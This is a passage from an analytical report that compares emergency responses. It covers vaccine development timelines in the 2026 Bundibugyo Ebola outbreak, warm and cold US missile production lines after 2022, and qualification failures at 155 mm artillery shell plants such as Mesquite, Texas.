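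CEPI's plan for a vaccine in 100 days relies on warm platforms, prototype vaccines for each virus family and trial networks that can start at once. Only some of these existed in May 2026, so the outbreak is a rough test of how much each one matters.

### From the first report to the efficacy trial

The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS), which monitors progress towards the 100 Days Mission, kept a public clock for the outbreak and published an update every 15 days. The clock started with the international emergency, which WHO declared on 17 May. The updates for days 15 and 100 give that date, but IPPS's *Ebola (Bundibugyo) Day 75* (2026) gives 18 May, the day the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC) declared a separate continental emergency. The table counts from WHO's declaration.

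| Date in 2026 | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5 May | −12 | WHO receives the first report of cases |
| 15 May | −2 | The DRC declares the outbreak |
| 17 May | 0 | WHO declares an international emergency |
| 20 May | 3 | CEPI has activated six standing networks |
| 1 June | 15 | CEPI announces funding for three vaccines |
| 2 July | 46 | First patient joins a trial of treatments |
| 24 July | 68 | First volunteer receives Oxford's Bundibugyo vaccine |
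| 31 July | 75 | WHO's advisers recommend a trial of Ervebo, the Zaire vaccine |
| 4 August | 79 | First volunteers receive Moderna's Bundibugyo vaccine |
| 25 August | 100 | No approved vaccine |
| 23 October | 159 | The Tumaini efficacy trial begins, with Ervebo |
| 30 November | 197 | Oxford's vaccine enters Tumaini |

Manufacturing was the fastest step. The Serum Institute of India, which makes the Oxford vaccine, took 14 days to produce enough of the active ingredient for the first trials. CEPI's *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026) counts from when the company received the essential materials, so the figure excludes preparing the seed virus. The company took 16 days for a Rift Valley fever vaccine in 2025, which suggests that the speed is repeatable.

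The Serum Institute also made far more vaccine than the early trials needed, before anyone knew whether it worked. It had 620,000 doses in storage by day 75, and about the same number four months later, when Oxford's vaccine entered the efficacy trial. CEPI's 2022 plan named manufacturing as the likely bottleneck after day 100, but in this outbreak the doses were ready before the trial was. A pandemic would need thousands of times as many doses, so this result is weak evidence about manufacturing on that scale.

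Oxford's vaccine took 68 days from WHO's emergency declaration to the first injection, compared with 84 days for its COVID-19 vaccine. Moderna's took 79 days, longer than its COVID-19 vaccine, which took 46 days from the declaration, or 65 from the release of the virus's genetic sequence. Moderna was probably slower this time partly because by 2020 researchers had already worked out the antigen on a related coronavirus and tested it in mice. CEPI acknowledges that in May 2026 there was no substantial data on a Bundibugyo vaccine made with any of the rapid platforms.

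The longest stage was the 129 days between the first injection of Oxford's vaccine and its entry into the efficacy trial, nearly twice the time from the emergency declaration to the first injection. Oxford's early trial was small, with 50 healthy adults, and the first ten all received the vaccine so that researchers could check its safety before continuing. CEPI's plan had allowed about 60 days for early human trials and ten for review, with authorisation at the end, but Oxford's vaccine was only starting the efficacy trial on day 197.

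### A field test that missed the virus

The response had already lost time before WHO declared the emergency. The usual field test in Ebola outbreaks runs on GeneXpert, an automated machine used near patients. IPPS's *Day 15 of the 100 Days Mission Ebola Clock* (2026) reports that this test detects Zaire virus but not Bundibugyo. The provincial laboratory in Bunia, capital of Ituri, the hardest-hit province, got negative results on samples that later tested positive with a broader method. Few places outside reference laboratories had that method, so health workers were slow to confirm cases and isolate patients.

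Nobody knows how many days were lost to this. CEPI estimates that less than two weeks passed between the first case and the first report to WHO, but the virus had probably been spreading for longer. CEPI's estimate would require growth from one case to 515 in about 45 days, doubling every five days. From early June to late August, confirmed cases doubled about every 23 days, even though laboratories were testing far more people.

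Testing expanded quickly once laboratories knew what to look for. IPPS's *A hundred days into an Ebola outbreak, the world moved fast* reports that capacity rose from 30 tests a day to 3,000 within eight weeks, and that the number of laboratories rose from two to 19. On day 100, health workers still had no test they could use at the bedside without a laboratory or district hospital. That matters in eastern DRC, where bad roads and fighting make it hard to move samples.

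A test for several Ebola viruses at once might have detected Bundibugyo virus in the first sample, and would have cost much less than most of what followed. But designing a detection system around the last emergency is an easy mistake, because Zaire virus had caused most earlier Ebola outbreaks.

### No advanced vaccine and one missing factory

On day 15, no Bundibugyo vaccine was clean enough to give to people. WHO's advisers had chosen two candidates to develop first, one from Oxford and one from the nonprofit IAVI. IAVI's candidate uses the same kind of carrier virus as Ervebo, the only licensed Ebola vaccine.

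IAVI's candidate was related to a more encouraging vaccine than Oxford's was, but Oxford's already had a manufacturer. CEPI funded both candidates, along with Moderna's, on 1 June. It did not announce a manufacturer for IAVI's trial doses, Hilleman Laboratories in Singapore, until 30 July, and by then Oxford's vaccine had reached its first volunteers. Oxford's moved faster largely because the Serum Institute already had a partnership with Oxford and CEPI, and its staff had used the production process before.

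Comparison with a 2025 outbreak in Uganda makes the harm of having no tested candidate clearer. That outbreak was caused by Sudan virus, another relative of Zaire with no licensed vaccine. But IAVI already had a candidate, and Global Health Now (2025) describes how Ugandan researchers quickly started a trial among patients' contacts. A trial could start with an unlicensed vaccine, provided that doses were ready for use in people.

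### CEPI's six standing networks

Within three days of the emergency declaration, CEPI activated six networks of institutions that it had recruited in advance. The networks cover immunology laboratories, animal studies, epidemiology, manufacturing, clinical research and regulation. They helped develop laboratory tests for immune responses, share out scarce capacity for animal experiments, adapt trial protocols and discuss with regulators what evidence the regulators would need.

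Because of this preparation, the Uganda Virus Research Institute, a member of the laboratory network, already had test methods, chemical supplies and blood samples from Ebola survivors, all of which it could adapt to Bundibugyo. One of its researchers told CEPI that without this work the staff could only have watched, since they would have had no contact with survivors and nothing to run tests with.

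Activating a network did not always make it usable. Access to animal studies was limited at first, and CEPI had to find new partners. Scientists also had to wait for samples that partner laboratories already held, because nobody had agreed the terms of transfer or arranged secure transport across borders beforehand. In its own account, CEPI attributes these constraints as much to governance as to logistics, and recommends negotiating the agreements in advance and rehearsing with the partners.

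### A licensed vaccine that took 159 days to reach a trial

Ervebo was the closest thing to a stockpile in this outbreak. Manufacturers had already made it, regulators had licensed it against Zaire virus, and hundreds of thousands of people in Africa had received it. But it was unclear whether it would also protect against Bundibugyo.

WHO's advisory group on vaccines first considered the matter at meetings on 19 and 25 May and judged the evidence insufficient (WHO, 2026). On 31 July it reversed its position and recommended going straight to a phase III trial. According to the WHO report on the decision, the group by then had new results from infecting vaccinated monkeys and ferrets. Clinical Trials Arena reports that all four studies of people who had received Ervebo found antibodies that bind to Bundibugyo virus, but only at low levels.

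The original decision and its reversal may well both have been right, since the evidence changed between them. But the experiments that changed it did not depend on the outbreak, so researchers could have run them at any time since Ervebo was developed. The decision would then have taken a few days instead of 75.

Another 84 days passed between the recommendation and the first injection. A shortage of doses did not cause this delay. By day 100, the international group that manages the vaccine reserve had released 70,000 doses, 20,000 for the trial and 50,000 for health and frontline workers, and the first shipment had arrived (IPPS, 2026). The trial's organisers were still writing the protocol and assembling the partners at that point. CEPI's *Final preparations underway for pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial* (2026) shows that the trial still lacked ethical and regulatory approval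 on 13 October, day 149.

Trials of treatments started much sooner. The PARTNERS trial tests an antibody mixture and the antiviral remdesivir. Researchers finished its core protocol, which covers the whole virus family, at a workshop in Kampala in February 2024 and used it within three weeks of the declaration of a Marburg outbreak in Rwanda that September. In 2026 they added annexes for Bundibugyo virus and the affected countries, enrolled the first patient on day 46 and had 200 by day 94. A second trial, which also had a prepared protocol and gives people an antiviral after exposure, enrolled its first participant on day 60.

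The comparison is inexact because a vaccine trial among healthy contacts must meet a stricter safety standard than a trial among patients, half of whom may die, and it needs teams in the community as well as in hospitals. WHO's advisers had also chosen the treatments by day 15. Even so, PARTNERS enrolled its first patient about a month after that choice, while Tumaini took almost three months. A protocol written in advance seems the most likely explanation for much of the difference.

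### The funding gap

CEPI committed more than $60 million to Bundibugyo vaccines within two weeks of the emergency declaration, and the US State Department gave CEPI another $50 million on 12 June. Gavi made up to $40 million available for access to vaccines. By 20 July CEPI was publicly appealing for more. In *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough*, Lurie and Kelland, who both work for CEPI, put the funding gap at $128 million and warned that late-stage trials faced "life-threatening delays" unless it was filled.

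The wider response was short of money too. On 5 June Africa CDC and WHO requested $518 million for the countries affected or at risk, and by 24 August funders had paid out $333.2 million, or 64 percent.

It is unclear how much delay the shortage caused. CEPI does not link any particular delay to it, and an organisation appealing for funds has reason to stress the danger. The trial eventually started, and its list of funders was still growing in November. But such a shortage can slow a response without leaving much evidence, because organisers who are unsure of funding tend to put off hiring staff and opening sites.

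### How Tumaini works

Tumaini is a combined phase II and III trial based in Bunia. The DRC's national biomedical research institute and the University of Antwerp lead it, with funding from CEPI. It is an adaptive platform trial, so researchers can add vaccines to the same study as they become available and drop any that fail.

The trial recruits through ring vaccination. When a laboratory confirms a new case, health workers find people who had contact with the patient in the previous 21 days and invite them to take part. ABC News' *1st person inoculated in trial for Ebola vaccine* (2026) summarises the next steps from the trial's registry entry. On the first day, researchers randomly assign each participant to a candidate vaccine or the comparison group. On day 29 the groups swap, so everyone is eventually offered a candidate vaccine. Participants do not know who received what, and an independent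 committee reviews the data as they accumulate.

Every efficacy trial needs enough participants to fall ill, and recruiting in rings makes this more likely. Ebola spreads mainly among people who care for patients or bury them, so cases come in clusters. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia notes that this made conventional trials difficult in West Africa, where researchers eventually used rings to test the Zaire vaccine. Suppose a trial needs 100 cases in its comparison group. If 2 percent of contacts fall ill, the group needs 5,000 people. If researchers recruited from the general population and only 0.1 percent fell ill, it would need 100,000.

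The drawback is that some contacts are already infected when they join. Ervebo produces no antibodies for about the first ten days, so it can do little for someone who falls ill within a week, and those early cases are weak evidence of how well it works. WHO's advisers also warned that it might not do much to prevent symptoms or transmission, even if it prevents deaths. Tumaini therefore measures severe disease and death. If Ervebo reduced only those, it would help the people who receive it but do little to end the epidemic.

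Once the trial was running, the next vaccine joined much faster. WHO's *Two new candidate vaccines to join Ebola trial as treatment research advances* (2026) announced on 4 November that its experts had recommended adding the Oxford and Moderna vaccines. Oxford's entered the trial 26 days later, whereas Ervebo had taken 84 days from recommendation to first injection. CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026) reports that Moderna's doses were in the DRC by then and would enter the trial soon. A running trial is like a warm production line, since adding a vaccine requires an amendment instead of a new team, new sites and a new protocol.

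Both the trial and any later vaccination campaign depend on finding contacts, which remains difficult. In the eight weeks before December, health workers followed up between 79 and 84 percent of known contacts each week, against a target of 95 percent. Those figures exclude contacts who were never listed, so the true coverage is lower. CEPI's deputy head, Aurélia Nguyen, says in Kelland's *Bundibugyo and the 100 Days Mission* that more than 100 armed groups operate in the affected region. WHO also cites poor transport, weak mobile networks and frightened or displaced communities. Lurie and Kelland concluded on day 100 that surveillance and contact tracing were far too weak to support an effective vaccine roll-out.

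### Compared with West Africa in 2014–16

The early response was much faster in 2026 than in the West African epidemic. WHO declared an emergency 12 days after the first report of cases, compared with 138 days in the earlier epidemic. The first human dose of an experimental vaccine came 80 days after the first report, less than half the earlier time, even though researchers in 2014 already had vaccines against Zaire virus in early development.

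The gain was smaller for vaccine efficacy trials. IPPS says that in West Africa these trials began six months after the emergency declaration, and that trials in 2026 began "in a fraction of that time". This is true of the treatment trials and the first safety tests of vaccines. The vaccine efficacy trial had not yet started when IPPS published that statement. It began on day 159, a little over five months after the declaration. Oxford's vaccine, the first designed for this virus, joined the trial after six and a half months.

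Twelve years of investment in platforms and networks shortened the time between WHO's emergency declaration and the start of an efficacy trial by only about three weeks. The improvement looks larger when counted from the first report, with the wait falling from about 320 days in West Africa to 171 in the DRC, but 126 of the roughly 150 days saved came from WHO declaring the emergency sooner.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the 2026 response. The West African trials tested a vaccine made for the virus that was spreading, while nobody had such a vaccine in 2026, and the Congolese trial had to start in a conflict zone. Better platforms probably made up for some of those disadvantages, but they shortened the time to a first injection much more than the time to an efficacy trial.

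### Two readings of the result

CEPI describes the outbreak as a stress test that the 100 Days Mission passed in part. Nguyen said early on that a vaccine within 100 days was unlikely because the world lacked the head start that the plan requires, and correctly predicted that human testing could start in July. On this reading, the best-prepared stages went quickly and the neglected ones slowly, as the plan's supporters would expect. IPPS similarly described the gap between a phase I trial and an authorised vaccine as a test of existing preparedness "rather than a shortfall of the response".

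There is good evidence for this, but most of it comes from organisations that also promote the Mission and tend to measure the stages that improved. The results look less favourable when judged by the benefit to patients, who by December had received none from a Bundibugyo vaccine outside the trials. Deccan Chronicle's *First Human Testing Begins for Bundibugyo Ebola Vaccine* quotes Jean Kaseya, the head of Africa CDC, calling early trials "not an immediate solution for communities facing the outbreak today". It also reports that finding cases and tracing contacts quickly could prevent more deaths than ring vaccination alone. If so, spending some of the money for faster vaccines on contact tracers' wages instead might have saved more lives.

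The two readings rely on mostly the same facts but differ on whether a partial improvement is worth much when other stages delay the result. The timings support the critics on this point. The doses spent four months in storage, so making them in one day instead of 14 would have changed almost nothing.

A vaccine ready on day 100 could still have prevented many cases and deaths. More than half of the confirmed cases came after that date, as did about 3,400 of the confirmed deaths up to 2 December. The vaccine would have prevented only some of those deaths, because no vaccine reaches everyone and contact tracing was weak.

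If researchers had tested a Bundibugyo vaccine in a few dozen people before 2026, WHO's advisers could have recommended it as soon as the outbreak began. A rough calculation suggests that if organisers had then needed the same 84 days to set up Tumaini, the vaccine's efficacy trial could have started around day 84 instead of day 197. With a protocol as ready as that of PARTNERS, it might have started around day 46. Both estimates assume that the Serum Institute already had the seed virus and that the fighting would not have caused further delay.

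Neither preparation is expensive compared with the response. CEPI's whole early programme for the Oxford vaccine, including the seed virus, animal tests and trial doses, cost $8.6 million. But nobody knew in advance that Bundibugyo would cause the outbreak, so its relatives would have needed the same work. This work also requires steady attention between outbreaks, which is hard to maintain. The mandate of IPPS, which tracked this outbreak's response against the 100-day target, ends in February 2027, and in August it had not yet named a body to take over its tracker.

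## Warm and cold missile lines after 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States sent Ukraine thousands of missiles from its own stocks and ordered replacements. One factory that received these orders was about to open a new building, while another had delivered no new missiles to the US Army since 2005. The orders came within months of each other, from the same customer and with the same kind of emergency funding, so the results are a useful test of how much a warm line helps.

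### What a line loses when it stops

The Stinger, a shoulder-fired missile for shooting down low-flying aircraft, was delayed partly because a sensor part had gone out of production. The sensor, which has infrared and ultraviolet detectors, sits in the seeker that guides the missile to its target. According to Selinger's *Stinger missile production to rise 50% by 2025, US Army says*, engineers had to design a new sensor with the same physical properties and functions, then qualify it through a series of tests before it could go into the missile. The army expected the first missiles with the new sensor in 2026 and planned to use up the remaining old sensors in the meantime.

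A manufacturer that learns in time that a supplier will stop making a part can make a "lifetime buy", a single purchase of all the units it expects to need. But someone has to estimate that number and pay for the parts years before they are needed, and some parts deteriorate in storage.

Suppliers also leave when orders decline or better customers appear. *Ukraine* (2024), a review by Congress's spending auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes a weapons programme whose key supplier had left the defence market to focus on commercial sales. The programme bought a licence to redesign the part itself, and salvaged old ones from retired vehicles until it could find a new supplier. Suppliers that stay can be slow. One missile programme faced a 34-month wait for electronic parts that had previously taken 19 months, and avoided it only by ordering some of them early.

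Loidolt suggests that skilled labour may take longer to obtain than anything else in munitions production. Workers assemble the Stinger by hand, and by 2022 most of those who knew how had retired, so its manufacturer, Raytheon, called some of them back to help restart the line.

The equipment that tests finished missiles is specialised too. It takes a long time to build and is expensive to keep ready while a line is idle. By early 2024, the Pentagon had put $101 million of its emergency money into Stinger production, and GAO lists test equipment as the purchase.

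The army had sensible reasons for letting the line go cold. Its stocks were full, and it could extend the life of the missiles it had. The U.S. Army describes how an ammunition plant at McAlester refurbished old Stingers, sometimes with parts from missiles beyond repair. The army also expected a successor soon. Shephard's *US Army will replace Raytheon FIM-92 Stinger MANPADS* (2020) reported a plan to buy up to 8,000 new missiles by the 2026 budget year. Refurbishment kept old missiles usable, but it did not add to the stock or provide work for the people who built new ones.

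The Stinger programme started and stopped seven times to fill foreign orders. For these short runs the customer often supplied the rare, old components itself, so Raytheon did not have to rebuild its supply chain. Rocket motor production did stay warm. L3Harris (2024), which owns the motors' maker, says it had been producing them for decades for foreign sales and the army's refurbishment programme. A line can therefore be warm for one component and cold for another, and the first delivery has to wait for the cold one.

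### Loidolt's comparison of four missiles

In September 2024 the Pentagon published a list of munitions whose production had risen since the invasion and reported that it had invested $5.3 billion in production capacity. Loidolt objected that a list of successes cannot show that the money caused the increases, because it would omit weapons that received money but whose production did not rise.

His study of December 2025 therefore compares two missiles whose output rose substantially with two whose output did not. All four are guided weapons that the United States gave Ukraine before 2024, and officials or the manufacturer had said they wanted to speed up production of each. The US Army manages all four, so differences between the armed services cannot explain the results. Loidolt used army budget documents from 2002 to 2024 to compare how many missiles the army bought each year with how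 many the factory could make on a single shift and at its maximum rate. He then traced the history of each missile to see what had helped or delayed production.

The output figures below are Pentagon figures taken from *Defense Production for Ukraine*, a Congressional Research Service report by Nicastro, Bowen and colleagues (2024). The emergency spending figures come from GAO for the first three missiles and from Loidolt for the last.

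| Missile | Orders before the invasion | Monthly output, 2022 | Monthly output, 2024 | Change | Emergency money for production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stinger (anti-aircraft) | None from the US for 18 years | Not on the Pentagon's list | Not on the Pentagon's list | – | $101 million |
| Javelin (anti-tank) | Just enough to keep the line open | 175 | 200 | +14% | $78 million |
| GMLRS (guided artillery rocket) | Over 26,000 in 2017–21 | 833 | 1,167 | +40% | $121 million |
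| PAC-3 MSE (Patriot interceptor) | Over 1,000 in 2015–21 | 21 | 42 | +100% | $755 million |

Loidolt's article gives GMLRS production as 14,000 a month, but that is the yearly figure.

In May 2022 the US Army ordered 1,300 Stinger missiles for $624.6 million, under a type of contract that lets work begin before the two sides have agreed all the terms. The Pentagon and Raytheon at first thought production could resume in 2023. Problems with the sensor, a lack of trained workers and a shortage of rocket motors pushed expected deliveries back to at least mid-2026. According to L3Harris, the motor contract for the American replacement missiles did not come until 2024.

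Defense Daily reported that work on the order was due to finish by the end of June 2026. That date has passed, and it is unclear whether the army has received any of the missiles. In July Raytheon (2026) announced that it would double Stinger production with the help of European companies, but it did not report any deliveries on the 2022 order. Selinger's figures imply that the line was making about 40 missiles a month at some point after the invasion and was due to reach 60 by 2025. Even at 60 a month, with nothing going to other customers, 1,300 missiles would take almost 22 months.

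The Javelin line was open in 2022, but only just. The army office in charge wrote that year that it needed the combined orders of the army, the other US services and foreign governments to reach the minimum sustaining rate needed to keep the line open. A cancelled foreign order could therefore have put the line at risk.

Early in the war, the United States gave Ukraine about a third of its Javelins, and analysts estimated that replacing them would take around five years at the existing production rate. Lockheed Martin and Raytheon set out to double production, but they ran short of workers and rocket motors and needed new tools and test equipment. The maximum production rate listed in the US Army's budget documents fell after the invasion.

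**GMLRS.** The army and foreign governments bought these rockets in large numbers in the five years before the invasion, which gave managers a reason to look for problems early. They made lifetime buys of the custom chips in the guidance system. By 2021 the manufacturer had begun building up a second supplier of rocket motors, and the army had listed the components going out of production. Some problems still came as a surprise, and at the end of 2023 the army had to restart production of the containers that hold the rockets and update the guidance system again because of obsolete parts.

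**PAC-3 MSE.** This missile was the most complex of the four and had the largest percentage increase. Its managers kept a schedule for redesigning it, and before choosing each component they considered how soon it was likely to become obsolete. Lockheed Martin began expanding the factory in 2019 and opened the new building in October 2022, when Ukraine badly needed interceptors. The company had planned before the invasion to reach 500 missiles a year.

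### Whether earlier orders explain the difference

Loidolt concludes that orders and investments made before the invasion explain these differences better than anything the government did afterwards. Regular orders keep suppliers and workers in place, give companies a reason to invest, and expose problems while there is still time to fix them. The speed of contracting cannot explain the differences, because the government ordered all four missiles within months.

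Emergency funding explains little of the difference among the Stinger, Javelin and GMLRS. GMLRS received only about a fifth more than the Stinger, but its output rose by 40 percent while the army was still waiting for its first new Stingers. The PAC-3 MSE is a harder case because it received the most emergency money and also improved the most. The $755 million it received may cover more than GAO's figures, which count only projects to expand production, but the gap is large.

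The timing still supports Loidolt. Construction of the new PAC-3 factory had been under way for years before the emergency money arrived, and Nicastro and colleagues report that output had reached 500 missiles a year by early 2024, the rate Lockheed Martin had planned before the war. If emergency spending had made much difference by then, output should have exceeded that plan. It did so later, when the line reached an annual rate of 550 sooner than expected.

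The percentages are uncertain. PAC-3 production doubled from 21 a month, or 252 a year, according to the Pentagon's figures. But Nicastro and colleagues also cite a rate of 300 a year before 2022. From that starting point, the increase was 67 percent, which would still be the largest of the four. Cancian's doubts about official surge rates also apply to the army's maximum rates.

The Javelin fits the argument less well than the Stinger. A line that makes 2,100 missiles a year is hardly cold, even if it needs several customers to stay open. Nicastro and colleagues also cite research that found the Javelin among the slowest American precision weapons to manufacture. Some of the line's poor performance may therefore have come from the missile itself rather than from too few orders.

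Loidolt acknowledges that the four missiles are not a random sample and are not perfectly comparable. The sample is also so small that, even if earlier orders had no effect, the two missiles with the most orders would have the two largest increases by chance one time in six. The detailed histories provide further evidence, since a missing sensor part and a retired workforce very likely delayed the Stinger, whatever happened to the other three.

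Expected demand is a more serious problem for the argument. The army bought PAC-3 and GMLRS before the war partly because it meant to keep using them, and it stopped buying Stingers partly because it meant to replace them. A company would also be more willing to spend its own money on a missile with a long future, both before and after 2022. GAO found that the Pentagon planned multiyear contracts for PAC-3 and GMLRS, but not for Stinger or Javelin. Officials' reasons for not planning such contracts for some weapons included uncertain demand and programmes too old to benefit. Warm lines and strong expected demand went together, and four cases are too few to separate their effects.

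The biggest increase on the Pentagon's list was in 155 mm artillery shells, which Loidolt left out. They received over $2 billion in emergency money, but Army Times' *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155 mm ammo production* (2026) puts output in March 2026 at 36,000 a month, against a goal of 100,000.

Loidolt's data also end in 2024, which may be too early to judge the emergency spending. He wrote in May 2026 that its full results were still to come, and GAO had warned in 2024 that some projects would need several years to take full effect. For Javelin, the benefits are starting to appear. Lockheed Martin (2025) reported that new tools and test equipment had come into use that year, about three years after the first emergency orders. In *Scaling Up Javelin Supply Chain*, the company expected to reach its higher production rate in 2026. If that rate is the target of 3,960 a year reported by Nicastro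 and colleagues, Javelin output will have risen by 89 percent since 2022, more than twice the percentage increase GMLRS had achieved by 2024. PAC-3 production has also kept growing, to around 600 a year according to Fox News, even though Lockheed Martin has had little time to use its $4.7 billion April contract for faster production (Ames 2026, *U.S. Army advances accelerated PAC-3 MSE production through contract action*).

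Spending on the whole replacement effort shows a similar delay. Congress provided $45.8 billion to replace what the Pentagon had sent to Ukraine from its own stocks. By 30 June 2026, more than four years into the war, the Pentagon had committed $42.1 billion of this but paid out only $18.9 billion, according to the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve's *Operation Atlantic Resolve Including U.S. Government Activities Related to Ukraine* (2026). Payments are an imperfect measure of deliveries, since some contractors receive money as they work and Congress provided part of the funding only in 2024.

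Emergency money therefore seems to raise production, but it takes three or four years, whereas lines with recent orders responded within two years. Loidolt's conclusion holds for a war that the United States must fight with what it can make in the first two years, but it weakens the longer the war lasts.

### Paying to keep production warm

Loidolt recommends that the Pentagon treat continuous production of selected munitions as a readiness requirement. At present each service decides every year how many missiles to buy, and it can easily cut its order to fund other programmes. The cut frees money at once, but the damage to the production line may not show until a war. If continuous production were a requirement, the Pentagon would fund it every year, whether or not it needed more missiles.

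Foreign sales could pay for some of this. Raytheon counts 24 countries that use the Stinger, and their orders could fill gaps in American demand and lower the cost of each missile. But the seven restarts of the Stinger programme show that occasional foreign orders are not enough. They would have to be regular and, together with American orders, stay above the minimum sustaining rate. Loidolt suggests that allies could also buy and produce missiles jointly with the United States.

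The obvious objection to a warm line is that it makes weapons nobody would otherwise want. In 2021 the army had all the Stingers it needed and was planning to replace them. Buying more would have taken money from something else, perhaps from the replacement.

The 2022 order averaged about $480,000 a missile, which may include some of the cost of restarting production. If 200 missiles a year would have kept the line open, a figure chosen only for illustration, production would have cost $96 million a year at that price, or about $1.7 billion for 3,600 missiles over 18 years. The United States has since given Ukraine more than 3,000 Stingers, which would cost about $1.4 billion to replace at the same price. With hindsight, keeping the line warm would have cost roughly $300 million more than replacing the missiles later, plus storage and refurbishment, but the army would already have had the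 missiles and a working line to make more.

Without the war, most of the $1.7 billion would have been wasted. Researchers also study the Stinger because demand came back, so it makes the case for warm lines look stronger than it is. Lines that closed and were never missed get little attention, but a policy of keeping lines warm would mean paying for some of those too.

The objection is weaker when it relies on a successor arriving on time. Under the army's 2020 plan, thousands of new missiles would have been delivered by the 2026 budget year. Defense Daily's *Army Details Stinger Replacement Plan, Aims To Start Production Of 10,000 Missiles* describes a later plan to start production in 2027. *The US Army wants thousands of air defense missiles to replace the Stinger* (Peck, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the army wanted 11,000 missiles, with deliveries from 2028. Two months later, the army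 was inviting more designs to test the following year, according to *Army Widens Stinger Surface-To-Air Missile Replacement Search* (Trevithick, 2026). It has gone back to buying the Stinger in the meantime. Army Recognition's *New US $580M Stinger order signals long-term commitment to allied air-defense resilience* reports that a September 2025 contract extends production through 2031. It would have been safer to keep the old line open until the new one was delivering.

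Where full production costs too much, the Pentagon could keep only the slowest parts of a line warm. Lifetime buys of GMLRS chips and planned redesigns of the PAC-3 did this for electronics, and Birkler's "smart shutdown" would do so for tools and know-how. Loidolt also suggests buying simpler weapons that could substitute for the advanced ones while production increases. A store of sensor parts might have made the Stinger's redesign unnecessary, but Raytheon would still have had to find people who knew how to build the missile.

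## Plants that could not deliver when called on

American missile lines struggled after 2022 because they lacked parts and people. Two other emergency programmes had buildings, machines, staff and hundreds of millions of dollars, but much of their output was unusable. An artillery plant in Texas had not produced one acceptable shell body by the summer of 2026, and a vaccine plant in Baltimore ruined hundreds of millions of doses in 2020–22. Both failed at qualification, a step that planners take for granted when they set production targets.

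### What the output has to prove

To form a shell body, presses forge a hot block of steel into a tube. The tube cools for four hours before workers check its dimensions, machine it, press one end into a nose, heat-treat it and machine it again, according to the U.S. Army's *Scranton Army Ammunition Plant Manufactures and Ships Large-Caliber Ammunition Metal Parts*. Before a new line can supply the army, its operator must pass a first article test, which shows that the line can make shells to the army's specification. The Citizens' Voice (2023) reports that inspectors at Scranton mark failed shells with a red X, and that an army depot tests a sample from every batch before any of it is sent to be filled with explosive.

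The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) holds vaccine makers to rules called current good manufacturing practice, which cover training, cleaning, records and equipment as well as the product. Testing a few vials can miss contamination elsewhere in a batch, so regulators also want evidence that the manufacturer has the process under control.

Qualification therefore adds a factor to the arithmetic of output. If Q is everything a plant makes and y is the share that passes, usable output is

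**U = y × Q**

More machines or longer shifts raise Q. If y is zero, they only produce scrap faster.

### The 155 mm expansion, plant by plant

The Pentagon planned to be producing 155 mm shells, the army's standard artillery round, at a rate of 100,000 a month by October 2025. Five months after that date, output was only 36,000 a month, up from about 14,000 before Russia invaded Ukraine. The Pentagon's internal watchdog, the Department of War Office of Inspector General, assessed the results in its *Evaluation of the DoW’s Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (2026). (The Department of War is the current administration's name for the Defense Department.) The army had spent $4.5 billion on producing the shells by September 2025, according to Vandiver (2026).

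Some factories make the metal bodies of shells, and others fill them with explosive and pack them. Army Times reported that the inspectors identified the metal bodies as the limit on reaching 100,000. The table gives the inspectors' findings for the plants that make the bodies, from Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal*.

| Plant | Monthly target | Monthly output, March 2026 | State of the plant |
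|---|---|---|---|
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 | New equipment could not meet the specification |
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 | Trouble upgrading equipment |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | 10,000 | Below target |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 | On target |
| Total | 101,000 | 46,000 | |

Mesquite accounts for 30,000 of the 55,000 missing shell bodies and Scranton for another 20,000, though Mesquite has had most of the attention. Without Mesquite, the army expected to reach 71,000 a month by September 2026, the sum of the other three plants' targets.

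Official figures for the army's total output are hard to reconcile. A spokesman had earlier reported output of 40,000 a month and said the goal of 100,000 had been delayed to mid-2026, according to Defense Daily's *Army’s Goal To Build 100,000 155mm Rounds Per Month Delayed To Mid-2026*. In February 2026 the army's head of acquisition, Brent Ingraham, told Congress the figure was 56,000, according to Breaking Defense's *Army official ‘not happy’ as Mesquite facility’s 155mm production lags* (2026). The inspectors' figure for the following month was 36,000. Production may have fallen, but more likely some of these figures are for capacity or metal bodies and others are for finished rounds.

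The inspectors' figures show a gap of 10,000 between bodies and finished rounds. Some bodies may have been in transit, or the filling plants may also have been limiting output. The filling limit should ease, since the army expects to be able to fill and pack 140,000 rounds a month by December 2027. Production of the metal bodies has been harder to increase. ABC News' *Pennsylvania ammo plant boosts production of key artillery shell* put the combined output of the Scranton and Wilkes-Barre plants at 36,000 a month in August 2024, and the inspectors' figures from 19 months later give the same total.

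### Why the army bought an unproven process at Mesquite

In the autumn of 2022, General Dynamics, the defence contractor that also runs the Scranton and Wilkes-Barre plants, offered the army a new way of making shell bodies. ProPublica's *Fiasco in the Factory* (2026) describes what followed, drawing on interviews with 36 current and former employees of the company and the government. The equipment came from Repkon, a Turkish firm that had never had a Pentagon contract. Repkon's process adds a step called flow-forming, in which a machine spins the metal quickly while squeezing it into shape. In principle, the same equipment could make shells of several sizes. The main attraction was that Repkon had a production line available, while General Dynamics would have had to buy traditional equipment piece by piece.

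Repkon had designed that line for the M107, a shell that dates from 1958. The army wanted the newer M795, which uses a different steel and which the equipment had never made. Repkon told the Americans that other countries were using its machines for the older shell, but would not let them see those lines, citing its customers' privacy. The army issued the first contract in November 2022 without requiring General Dynamics to show that the equipment could make an acceptable shell from start to finish. It also ordered three lines, although the company had proposed one.

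General Dynamics began missing milestones within seven months. The factory opened in May 2024, but former workers told ProPublica that its flow-forming machines often cracked the steel and its presses misshaped nearly every shell. Breaking Defense's *Army ‘considering terminating’ General Dynamics’ oversight of new 155mm production lines* (2025) describes an army letter that lists six missed dates for the first article test between April 2024 and June 2025. General Dynamics kept shipping similar equipment for the third line after it was clear that the first did not meet the contract's technical requirements.

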